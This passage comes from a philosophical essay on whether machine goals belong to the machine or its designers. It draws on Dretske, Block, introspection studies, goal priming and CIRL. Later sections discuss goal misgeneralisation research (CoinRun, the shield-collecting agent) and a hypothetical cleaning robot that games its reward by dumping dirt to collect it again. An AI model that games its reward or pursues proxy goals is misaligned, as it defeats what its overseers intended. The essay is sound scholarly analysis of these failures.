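The second objection applies even if that claim is true. Calling a computer's intentionality derived means that the programmer's design is enough to explain what the computer is supposed to do. Being part of the explanation is not enough. Nanay points out that his shirt is white partly because he avoided dripping coffee on it that morning, but nobody would call its colour derived. Human intentionality is therefore derived in the same sense only if selection is enough to explain what a human mind is supposed to do.

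Nanay uses the heart to show why a history of selection may not explain what something is for. Selection favoured our ancestors' hearts for pumping blood. This explains what a living person's heart is for only if it is the same kind of organ as theirs, so we need to know what makes something a heart. We cannot answer that hearts are organs for pumping blood, because that function is what we were trying to explain. Structure does not help either, since a fish's heart is built differently from a crocodile's and a malformed heart is still a heart.

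If we instead classified organs by whether they develop from copies of the same genes, an eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian would be the same kind of organ. Counting only recent ancestors would exclude the foreleg, but it would also exclude the amphibian's eyes, which do seem to be the same kind of organ as the eagle's. Nanay thinks the only way to separate the two cases is to ask what selection favoured each organ for, which brings back the notion of function.

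The objection shows that "selection designed it" is a less simple explanation than "the programmer designed it". But it would also count against saying that selection gave hearts the function of pumping blood, and many biologists would rather tolerate some circularity than give that up. It also gives Samuel's side only limited support, since Nanay stresses that he has not shown that computers cannot think, or even that their intentionality differs from ours. He says we have to study how actual systems work to find out.

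### Goals acquired by learning

Dretske responded differently to the robot. In letters that Dennett quotes, he accepted that people could build a machine that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it as soon as they finished it. The functions its engineers planned would still be functions they had assigned, however well they had anticipated the robot's surroundings. But once the robot had learned from its environment, some of its states could have functions of their own.

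This is a large concession, although it may not cover every goal of a machine that learns. The checkers program learned how much to value mobility, but Samuel had decided that it should try to win. By Dretske's standard, the preference for mobility might be the program's own, while the goal of winning was still Samuel's.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske needed a sharp line between when a state is acquiring its meaning and when it has one. Suppose the robot learns to recognise charging points and one day tries to plug itself into a drain. It has mistaken the drain for a charging point only if the learning period is over, because until then its inner state does not mean "charging point". Fodor questioned whether anything marks the end of that period. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, likewise concludes that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to explain how misrepresentation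 is possible.

Fodor also noted that this account leaves no room for innate representations. Dretske accepted this because he thought that beliefs and desires explain only learned behaviour. Dennett finds this restriction arbitrary. He argues that if trial and error during one animal's life can give a state its meaning, trial and error over the history of a species should be able to as well.

The lack of a sharp line is a more serious problem for meaning than for ownership. We want to know whether the robot made a mistake at the drain, and "partly" is an awkward answer. But a goal can become someone's own gradually. Children often start working hard at school because their parents want them to and end up caring about it themselves, though nobody can say exactly when this changed.

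### What each answer costs

Dretske's view has the strange consequence that if a factory exactly copied the robot after a century of service, the copy would behave just as the original did but start out with no goals of its own.

Anyone who agrees with Samuel has to say whose goal the robot is pursuing once it has abandoned the sleeper. The sleeper would be horrified by the goal, and the programmers never thought of it. If we call it the programmers' intention because the robot arrived at it by following their rules, we have to accept that people can have intentions they know nothing about and would reject. It seems better to say that the programmers may be responsible for the goal, as an owner may be for the damage a dog does, without saying that the goal is theirs.

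Searle's supporters can say that the robot has no goals and only behaves as if it did. They must then accept that something could plan for a century, form alliances and explain its decisions without wanting anything. The sleeper would be just as badly off whether or not the robot had goals.

Dennett denies that people have special authority over what their thoughts mean, so he must also deny that they have special authority over what they want. If human goals are derived in the same way as the soft-drink machine's function, a change in someone's surroundings could in principle change their goals without changing anything in their head.

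Philosophers can agree that human goals came from something that had no goals and still hold that those goals are our own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, most theories that explain meaning through functions try to show how intentionality derives from natural things that are not mental. Supporters of these theories who say that our goals are our own despite this origin need a reason other than its origin to say that a machine's goal is not its own.

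## Whether an agent can act well on a goal it does not know

An agent may not know what goal it is pursuing, whoever the goal belongs to. The person who resigned from a secure job may have spent a year trying to get back to their home town without realising it. On the most demanding view of rationality, the resignation was not rational if they did not know they had this goal, but on the less demanding views it could have been.

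The human evidence on this question is easy to misread because people can be ignorant of what caused a choice and still know its purpose. A shopper may walk into a bakery because they smelled bread from the street, without realising that the smell influenced them, and still know that they want a loaf for lunch. Only ignorance of a choice's purpose would show that people act on goals they do not know.

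### Stockings, cords and faces

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked to explain what they did, people name whatever cause seems plausible, much as an onlooker would.

In their best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson found the position effect by accident while trying, without success, to influence people's choices by smell.

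They also describe an older experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one cord swinging. The person typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned Maier's hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord. This hint had helped nobody, but everyone who saw both hints credited it.

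Maier's participants did not know where their idea came from, but they knew its purpose, which was to get hold of both cords. The passers-by likewise knew they were looking for the best pair of stockings. Both studies show ignorance of causes. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people usually know more than observers do about their own plans, and that someone may know whether they were pursuing a particular intention.

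One experiment they discuss comes closer to ignorance of motives. Valins and Ray showed slides to people who were afraid of snakes and played them what they believed was their own heartbeat. It sped up at slides that warned of an electric shock, but not at pictures of snakes. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds without thinking they were heartbeats. But when asked, they did not report being any less afraid of snakes. They may have been wrong about their fear, but they knew they were trying to approach the snake, as the experimenters had asked.

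Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when an individual gives false reasons. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice.

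Participants noticed the switch at once in 46 of 354 cases (13%), and in no more than 26% when later reports of having noticed something are included. They noticed it no more often when the two faces looked very different. They explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as choices they had made. Some mentioned a feature that only the face in their hand had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of someone solemn.

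Johansson and colleagues named this effect *choice blindness*. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall and colleagues, 2010) reported it outside the laboratory too, with jam and tea. People noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the experimenters replaced cinnamon-apple jam with bitter grapefruit.

These participants seem not to have known what had attracted them to one option, which is more serious than overlooking the position of some stockings. They all knew that their task was to choose the more attractive face. A smile can make a face attractive to someone who is not looking for smiles, so being drawn to a warm smile does not show that a participant had the goal of finding one and lost track of it. The participants who missed the switch were not acting well on a hidden goal either, since they accepted an option they had just turned down.

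### How much people can report

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that psychologists have greatly exaggerated how often people are unaware of what drives their decisions. They think that to test awareness fairly, researchers must ask people about the information that actually determined their choice, soon after they made it and in conditions that make it easy to remember. Irrelevant pressures, such as a wish to please the experimenter, should not affect the answers.

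On their account, the researchers in the stocking study asked about the wrong thing. People probably looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred each pair to the previous one as long as it seemed no worse. If all the pairs are identical, this rule leads people to choose the last one. In that case, quality was the true reason for the choice, and position mattered only because it determined the order in which people looked. Similarly, someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one has not been unconsciously influenced by the day of the week.

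This is plausible, but it does not explain why nobody described the rule. One of the commentaries published with Newell and Shanks's review suggests that the experiment invited people to make something up, because there was no good reason to prefer any of the pairs. We cannot conclude from this experiment that people are bad at reporting their reasons when they have some. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related complaint that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

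When people do have reasons, they seem to know a fair amount about them. Newell and Shanks describe a study in which doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 imaginary patients. The researchers worked out how much weight each doctor gave to factors such as age and cholesterol. Ten months later, each doctor looked at twelve bar charts of these weights and picked the three that seemed closest to their own. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

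In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between options that differed in several respects, such as rental homes, and then report how they had chosen. Across five studies, accuracy varied a lot from person to person, but it was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

People in a card experiment knew which decks were better before their choices favoured those decks, although the experiment once seemed to show the reverse. Participants drew cards from several decks, some of which lost money in the long run. Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported that people had no hunch about which decks were better until they had made about 50 draws on average. When Maia and McClelland asked more specific questions, most people could identify a good deck after 20 draws, but their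 choices began to favour the good decks only after about 40. The experiment tested knowledge of means rather than goals, because everyone knew that the aim was to win money.

Newell and Shanks found little convincing evidence of unconscious influences in the research they reviewed. Yeates and other psychologists at the University of Exeter (2014) agreed that nobody has shown that an intelligent unconscious exists, but warned against concluding that unconscious influences never occur. Their caution seems right. Maier's participants, for example, did not seem to know what had helped them.

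### Priming a goal

The most direct way to show that people can act on an unknown goal would be to give them one without their noticing. Psychologists who study *goal priming* have tried this with words and pictures. In 2001, John Bargh and colleagues reported that people who solved a word-search puzzle containing words such as "win", "succeed" and "strive" found more words in later puzzles than people whose first puzzle contained neutral words. They concluded that the words had activated an unconscious goal of performing well.

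In *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (2013), Harris, Coburn and colleagues repeated the experiment with more participants and an experimenter who did not know which words each person had seen. The 98 people they analysed found an average of 17.8 of the 30 hidden words after seeing the achievement words and 19.4 after seeing the neutral ones. The difference was in the opposite direction to the one predicted and small enough to be chance. Bargh's group had reported a stronger effect after a five-minute delay, so Harris and colleagues tried that with 66 people and again found no effect.

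Studies that pool many experiments are more favourable to priming. Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, in *On Priming Action*, combined 133 studies that primed people with words connected with actions or goals. They found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the ordinary differences between people. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, found an effect of 0.37 standard deviations across 351 studies. For achievement goals relevant to work, *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship* reports an effect of 0.44 standard deviations.

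But such averages are too high if journals mostly publish experiments that find an effect. Shanks and Vadillo (2021), in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, cite research on whether reminders of money change behaviour, in which 62% of ordinary studies found an effect but only 11% of those registered in advance did. They also note that one estimate of the effect of goal priming in workplaces was twice as large as the effect of openly setting people a goal, which is hard to believe. When they reanalysed 13 results from such studies, they found signs of publication bias and samples too small to be reliable.

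Weingarten and colleagues checked for publication bias and thought it had affected their average only slightly. Still, the pooled results cannot outweigh the failed direct replications unless large, preregistered experiments start to find the effect. Replicability-Index's *Priming Automatic Behaviors* (2026) concludes that there is no good evidence that unnoticed words or images reliably change everyday behaviour.

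Even a reliable effect would not show that people had a goal they did not know about. Bargh's participants knew they were supposed to find words, and many would probably have said they wanted to do well. The achievement words would then have made them try harder at something they already knew they were doing, without their noticing the words' influence.

People may still have goals they are unaware of, as Arpaly's Emily might have when she left her doctorate on an impulse. To show that such goals exist, an experimenter would need to find someone who passes a devaluation test for an outcome they cannot name even when asked carefully.

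### Serving a goal that only someone else knows

A formal model gives a clearer example of acting well without knowing one's exact goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot. The person knows the reward function, but the robot starts with only a probability for each function the person might have. Each sees what the other does, and both receive the same reward, which depends on the person's reward function.

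Suppose an assistant has to bring someone a drink. It thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the person wants coffee and a 0.4 probability that they want tea. The right drink scores 10 points and the wrong one scores 0. If the assistant guesses coffee, its expected score is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it asks first, it will bring the right drink but lose 1 point for interrupting, so it scores 10 − 1 = 9. Asking is better than guessing as long as the interruption loses fewer than 4 points.

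The answer may be wrong, perhaps because the person misheard the question. If this happens with probability *e* whichever drink they want, an assistant that asks and acts on the answer can expect 10(1 − *e*) − 1, subtracting 1 for asking. Asking is worthwhile if this is more than 6, which it is when *e* is below 0.3.

The assistant should also stop asking once it is sure enough. If it thinks there is a 0.95 probability that the person wants coffee, guessing gives 9.5 on average, while asking for a reliable answer still gives only 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, in any such game, the two players can do as well as possible even if the robot tracks only the current situation and its probabilities for the person's reward function, without remembering the full history.

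The person can help by acting differently from how they would act alone. In an example from the same paper, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Suppose the person values each paperclip at 0.48 and each staple at 0.52. Alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that saw two staples might conclude that the person much preferred staples and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04 but can show the robot that they are nearly indifferent, so that it makes 50 of each, worth 50.

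*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve these games, which also works when the person does not act perfectly rationally. In the larger problems this method made solvable, the person again taught the robot through their actions, and the robot did better by interpreting those actions as teaching.

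The model assumes that the person knows what they want. The human experiments suggest that this assumption is reasonable for a question such as "Tea or coffee?" but less safe for "Why do you want it?". They also suggest that the assistant should not take silence as confirmation that it brought the right drink, since most people accepted the wrong jam. The assistant can learn only about possibilities it has considered. If it gives water a probability of zero, nothing the person does will convince it that they want water.

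### Knowing a goal under one description

A defender of the view that rational agents must know their goals can reply that the assistant did know its goal, which was to bring whatever this person wanted. It just didn't know which drink that was. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' description of the robot supports this reply. They say that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should have the fixed objective of maximising the person's reward, rather than start to want coffee itself. It should get better at meeting that objective as it learns what the person wants.

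People often know a goal under one description but not another. A detective looking for whoever broke into a shop may be looking for the shopkeeper's nephew without knowing it. Still, it would be odd to say that the detective does not know what they are trying to do.

The reply refutes the claim that an assistant must be acting blindly if it does not know that the person wants coffee. An assistant whose goal is "what this person wants" knows whose answer matters and why asking is worth an interruption. It can also fail by its own standard, because bringing tea to someone who wants coffee is a mistake whether or not the assistant realises it. Korsgaard held that having an end requires committing to it, and people can commit to helping a friend before they know what the friend will ask for.

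But the reply has to exclude descriptions that are too uninformative. Any agent's goal fits the description "whatever I am after", and if knowing that were enough, the requirement would exclude only agents that know nothing about themselves. The person who resigned could have said, perhaps truthfully, that they wanted to do what was best for them, but that would not have helped them decide between two job offers. A better requirement is that the agent must know its goal under a description that helps it find out what would count as success. "Serve this person" meets this requirement when the person is there to ask.

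Even this leaves the agent less able to criticise its goals. The assistant could consider whether it should serve this person at all, but it could not consider whether coffee is a bad idea at midnight until it at least suspected that the person wanted coffee. If the point of knowing a goal is to question it, the assistant needs to know the more specific description too.

The reply also assumes that the assistant *knows* the general description, which the model does not require. A designer could build the objective of serving the person into the calculation that compares guessing with asking. The assistant would then ask at the right times even if it were unaware of the objective and could not state it. So the example shows that an agent can act well if it represents its goal under a useful description. The defender needs a different argument to show that the agent must also be aware of that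 goal, because awareness would not change the assistant's choice between guessing at 6 and asking at 9.

### Learning from reward without a description

An agent can learn to serve a goal without storing any description of it. Suppose an assistant keeps one number for tea and one for coffee, and always brings the drink with the higher number. After each delivery it receives a reward of 10 or 0, and replaces that drink's number with the average of the old number and the reward. It has no record of what the reward is for, or of a person who wants something.

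If the person always wants tea, this assistant may soon do as well as one that represents what the person wants. But suppose its numbers are 10 for tea and 4 for coffee when the person says they have switched to coffee. Hearing this changes neither number, so the assistant brings tea the next morning, and the number for tea falls to 5. It brings tea again, the number falls to 2.5, and it then tries coffee. An assistant that represents the person's wishes and understands what they said can bring coffee the first time. The simpler assistant is like the extensively trained rats that kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted.

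If the simpler assistant could also store numbers for asking and for following each answer, it might learn to ask questions because asking had led to higher rewards. Asking would therefore not reliably distinguish the two assistants. A better test would be an unfamiliar kind of evidence, such as a note on the desk that says "no more tea, please". An assistant that can read and represents its goal as bringing what the person wants could use the note immediately, while the simpler one would have to learn from rewards how to respond to it.

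People can also learn from rewards in this way, perhaps without noticing. In experiments that Nisbett and Wilson discuss, participants said words aloud, and the experimenter responded with "good" or "uh huh" to certain kinds, such as plural nouns, which the participants then began to say more often. Early researchers thought participants were unaware of the connection, but later researchers questioned participants at length and found that everyone who had learned was aware of it. Rosenfeld and Baer then disguised the connection by letting a participant believe that he was the experimenter, while the supposed subject was rewarding him. Even under extensive questioning, he showed no awareness that the other person was influencing what he said.

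His behaviour served an outcome he could not have named, the other person's approval. He may not have been pursuing approval, even though this looks like the best human example of acting well on an unknown goal. The rewards could have directly strengthened a way of speaking, as they strengthened the simpler assistant's tendency to bring tea. In that case he had no represented goal to be unaware of, or to know under a more general description.

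## Whether it matters that behaviour was prescribed, selected or learned

An assistant may bring tea every morning because past rewards have favoured tea, or because an engineer wrote "bring tea" into its program. As long as the person wants tea, nobody watching could tell the difference, but the behaviour is prescribed only in the second case. A designer can also prescribe just a goal, such as bringing whatever the person wants, and leave the assistant to work out what to do.

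*Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017) defines AI by this openness. It describes AI research as designing artefacts that can reach a goal without a programmer having specified every step. It contrasts a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers with one that buys shares in whichever company looks best on the day's data. The programmer knows in advance which numbers the first program will print but not which shares the second will buy.

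Behaviour can be unpredictable in this way and still be prescribed. If the share-buying program follows fixed criteria, its programmer has already decided what it will do with any data it might receive, without knowing which data will arrive.

### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose behaviour is entirely prescribed. A team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour and keeps those in which one party's remarks are all sensible. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

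The machine would talk as sensibly as a person, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside the system that produces it.

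Block thinks that if people built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is even if our parents did a great deal to produce it. He therefore denies that any machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers, as Samuel thought any program's intentions did. The conversation machine lacks intelligence because its programmers thought of every reply, not because they built it.

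An obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. If only 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. Storing just one reply to each thing the person might say would reduce this to 10⁷⁵⁰, because only the person's 50 remarks would then multiply the possibilities. By the person's sixth remark there would already be 10⁹⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

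Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, and one possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. He considers a revised definition that excludes machines whose search grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. But this adds a condition on what happens inside the machine, so anyone who accepts it has conceded his point that intelligence depends on more than behaviour.

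A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. The machine could not continue the conversation after its hour was up, but Block replies to such objections that people cannot talk forever either.

His argument seems right about the definition, but the size of the table still affects what we can infer from behaviour. A real system that can talk sensibly for an hour about anything must produce many of its replies without looking up whole conversations. Good behaviour across a wide enough range of situations is therefore evidence that nobody prescribed each response.

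### The wall-follower, the robot and the wasp

Orseau and colleagues describe a device that follows walls using a lookup table with only 24 entries, each giving the device's next move. It turns left when there is a wall in front of it and otherwise keeps going. We can predict every move from the table without referring to a goal, even though an onlooker might think the device wants to avoid walls.

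Prescribed behaviour can look much more purposeful than this. Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that rolls forward, scans with its camera and fires a laser at anything that looks blue enough. It seems to want to rid the world of blue objects. But if a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot fires at the hologram every time and ignores the projector. If someone fits a lens that makes yellow objects look blue, the robot does not resist and then shoots yellow objects.

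Alexander concludes that destroying blue things was the goal of whoever commissioned the robot, and that the robot just executes a behaviour. But where there are no holograms or trick lenses, the goal predicts the robot's behaviour about as well as its program does. Whether a goal fits a system's behaviour can therefore depend on where we observe the system.

In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai imagined another robot that behaves the same way but models the world as a grid of coloured cells. It predicts that shooting a blue cell will change the cell's colour, and it prefers there to be less blue. This robot represents a goal, but it would also keep firing at holograms, because its model leaves them out. If we could correct that model, Wei Dai's robot should stop wasting shots. Alexander's would carry on even if we added a separate module containing a full account of how projectors work, because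 nothing would connect that information to the laser.

Writers on the mind have often treated the digger wasp as a natural example of such a robot. The wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow, goes inside, and then comes out to drag the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again. In the version that Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made famous, she can repeat this forty times without ever pulling the cricket straight in.

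Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced this to the naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported forty repetitions by one wasp. But Fabre also found a colony whose wasps began dragging their crickets straight in, some after two or three trials. In the most systematic test Keijzer describes, Jane Brockmann moved the prey up to 15 times for each of 31 wasps. Twelve went back inside every time and ten broke out of the loop. The other nine gave up searching or did not finish for other reasons.

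Going back inside may not be a mistake, either. Some wasps use the visit to turn round so that they can pull the prey in. Brockmann also thought that repositioning the prey each time helps stop it getting stuck. Wasps of another species inspect several nests and then, sometimes a day later, bring each larva an amount of food that depends on what they found in its nest.

The popular story therefore makes selected behaviour look more like prescribed behaviour than it is. Natural selection can favour a routine because it usually works, but nobody prescribed what a wasp should do when a scientist moves her cricket. Some wasps also change what they do after a few attempts.

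### Prescribing only the goal

Suppose a town has 20 roads, each either open or closed, giving 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. To prescribe the route for a single journey, a designer would have to specify a route for every combination. A route planner only needs a map, a list of closures, a destination and a method for finding the shortest open route.

In a sense, the planner's program also settles the route for every combination in advance, but the designer chose only the method and may be surprised by some of the routes. The planner's goal also gives us a standard for mistakes. If the planner sends a driver the long way round when a shorter road is open, it has made a mistake, whereas the blue-minimising robot follows its program perfectly when it shoots at a hologram.

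A lookup table need not contain prescribed behaviour. Someone could run the planner for all million combinations, save the routes and delete the planner. That would leave only a table of routes that nobody had thought of. The table could not plan, so it could not adjust its routes if the town built a new road. Still, describing its contents as the shortest routes to the destination would be much briefer than listing them.

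Like the wall-following device, AlphaGo's policy network only reacts, but it is easiest to describe as wanting to win. Only reacting therefore does not make talk of goals unhelpful. Such talk adds little about the device because its designer chose every response and a small table covers them all.

The same questions have different answers for the different kinds of system:

| System | Who foresaw the response? | What happens in a new situation? | What counts as an error? | What would change the behaviour? |
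|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-following table | Its author, entry by entry | The same 24 entries apply | A move that departs from the table | Rewriting an entry |
| Blue-minimising robot | Its programmer, through a rule about colour | It fires if the camera registers blue | A departure from the program; a wasted shot is an error only for its makers | Rewriting the rule |
| Digger wasp | Nobody | She may repeat her routine or find a way round it | Failing to provide for her young, judged by function | Experience, in some wasps; selection over generations |
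| Route planner | Nobody chose each route, though the designer chose the method | It finds a new route if the change is on its map | Missing the best route to its destination | A new destination or map |
| Network trained by reward | Nobody | It depends on what the network came to track in training | It depends on whose goal we judge by | Further training |

### When the coin moved

An experiment with the video game CoinRun illustrates why it is hard to say what counts as an error for a trained network. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to cross levels full of obstacles and enemies. The only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end,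 still avoiding the obstacles competently.

This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but behaves as if pursuing a different goal from the one that training rewarded. The reward was correct throughout, but it could not favour the goal of reaching the coin over the goal of moving right, because both would have produced the same behaviour in the training levels. When the experimenters placed the coin at a random position in just 2% of training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it.

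Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right by letting it pass through the wall at the end. It kept going all 114 times it got there. Its training had also produced a *critic*, a component that estimates how much reward to expect and helps to adjust the policy. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic had therefore come to track different things, and neither tracked the coin.

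In another test, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, so the choice is an error only if the designer wanted lines.

The same thing can happen without such an artificial arrangement of prizes. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent to collect apples while avoiding monsters, which it could destroy by picking up shields. Its training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step games, it kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters, when it could have been collecting apples, although it had never been rewarded for collecting shields. Agents trained on 100-step games learned to switch to apples.

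Behaviour consistent with a goal can also arise without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave a language model ten examples of solving sums with two unknowns by asking the user for their values. When they then asked it for 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. They call such behaviour consistent with a goal whether or not the model represents one.

### Whether training can pin down a goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few exceptions in training may not be enough to teach the intended goal. Suppose a simulated mouse scores 1 for finding cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the top-left corner of 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner scores 0.99 on average, and one that always finds the cheese scores 1. Training rarely produces a perfect policy. If it stops at any policy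 that scores within 0.02 of the best average, it could produce either mouse.

They suggest concentrating on the mazes where the policy has the most *regret*, which is the difference between its score and the best possible score. For the corner-seeking mouse, these are the mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, and its regret there is 1. Training that accepted a worst-case regret of at most 0.02 would reject this policy.

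Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation across all the situations it covers. The versions they tested were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes failed. The method also depends on whether designers can create the unusual situations and reward the right behaviour in them. For ordinary training, they show only that misgeneralisation is possible when exceptions are rare. In CoinRun, exceptions in 2% of levels helped a great deal.

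Rewards alone do not determine an agent's goal. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that, like the one that ran past the coin, trained with coins only at the right-hand end. It then continued learning in levels where the coin was elsewhere, without any reward information there, and came to pursue the coin. The two agents had the same kind of rewards but learned from them differently.

The order of training matters too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, most of them in two stages. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which it reached first. They scored each object based on an agent's choices in some pairs, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in 89.73% of the remaining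 pairs. The agents' preferences were thus fairly consistent, although they had never had to choose between objects during training.

Agents were often still attracted to features of their first goal after the second stage, even if their second goal lacked those features. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could considerably change the agent's preferences. Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour did, whereas the agent that chose the yellow gem had followed colour. Brown and Young could still predict the agents' choices well from their training histories, using a simple model of how each stage changes the value of different features.

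### Three goals that can differ

In the CoinRun experiment, the reward matched what the designers wanted, but the agent's behaviour fitted a different goal. The designers' goal, the training reward and the fitted goal can also all differ. Suppose a company wants clean floors and rewards a robot for each gram of dirt it picks up. In the training rooms, the dirt is always under tables, and the robot learns to go under tables. If the dirt is by the door, this robot will miss it and get no reward. A robot that had learned to maximise the reward would clean by the door, but it might also empty its dust bag onto the floor and collect the same dirt again.

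The company needs to change the reward to stop a robot from recycling dirt, but to vary the training rooms to stop one from heading for tables. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two problems by how well the system scores. A system trained on a badly chosen reward scores well while doing something unwanted, whereas one whose goal has misgeneralised scores badly.

The goal a network learns can differ from the goal its training rewarded, because the network need not store any record of what its rewards were for. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants but produced people who mostly care more about things like food and love than about leaving descendants.

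### Explanation, prediction and ownership

A behaviour's origin is often essential to explaining it. We can't understand why the CoinRun agent runs past a coin without knowing where the coins were during its training. Similarly, the wasp's return to her burrow looks stupid until we know what purpose the visit serves.

The origin of a behaviour matters for prediction mainly because we know so little about what is inside most systems. We could predict the wall-follower's moves from its table without knowing who wrote the table. Nobody can read a large network's settings in this way, so its training history may be the best guide to how it will behave somewhere new. We can also use that history to decide what to test, because a goal is most likely to misgeneralise where things that always occurred together in training no longer do.

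It is harder to say how much a goal's origin matters for calling it the system's own. Block's argument gives us a good reason to credit the programmer if the programmer thought of every response, as with the wall-follower. Johnson and Verdicchio go further and argue that whatever drives a machine can always be traced to a human designer's choice, even if the machine learns. They point out that a Microsoft chatbot learned racial slurs from Twitter users but did not learn to use internet banking, because its program and hardware limited what it could do.

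But people can limit what a machine does without sharing its goals. The CoinRun designers decided which moves were available and where to put the coins, which explains why the agent runs right. However, they did not want it to run past the coin and never rewarded it for doing so. If running right is a goal, it must be the agent's. It may not be a goal, because the experiment shows only that the goal fits the agent's behaviour, and an agent that moves right whenever nothing is in the way might not represent any goal.

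Learning a behaviour cannot be what makes the behaviour's goal the system's own either. Dretske's view has the odd consequence that an exact copy of a system has no goals of its own, and this would arise every time developers copied a trained network, which they can do by copying its settings. It seems better to treat a behaviour's origin as evidence of whether the system has a goal. If a designer settled every response, we can explain the behaviour without supposing that the system has one. If the system learned its responses, it may have a goal, but we would need to find out what the system represents.

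## What AI systems represent and report about their goals

Researchers can record every number that a neural network computes and change any of them, which nobody can do with a rat's brain. They cannot tell what the numbers mean just by looking at them, so they often train a *probe*, a small program that predicts something, such as where an object is, from part of the network's activity. A successful probe shows that the activity contains this information, but the network may not use it. To find out whether the network represents a goal, researchers therefore also alter the activity and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

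### Plans inside a puzzle-playing network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used both methods on a network that had learned to play the puzzle game Sokoban from rewards. The agent must push four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls, and one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. The network had no built-in model of the game for trying out moves.

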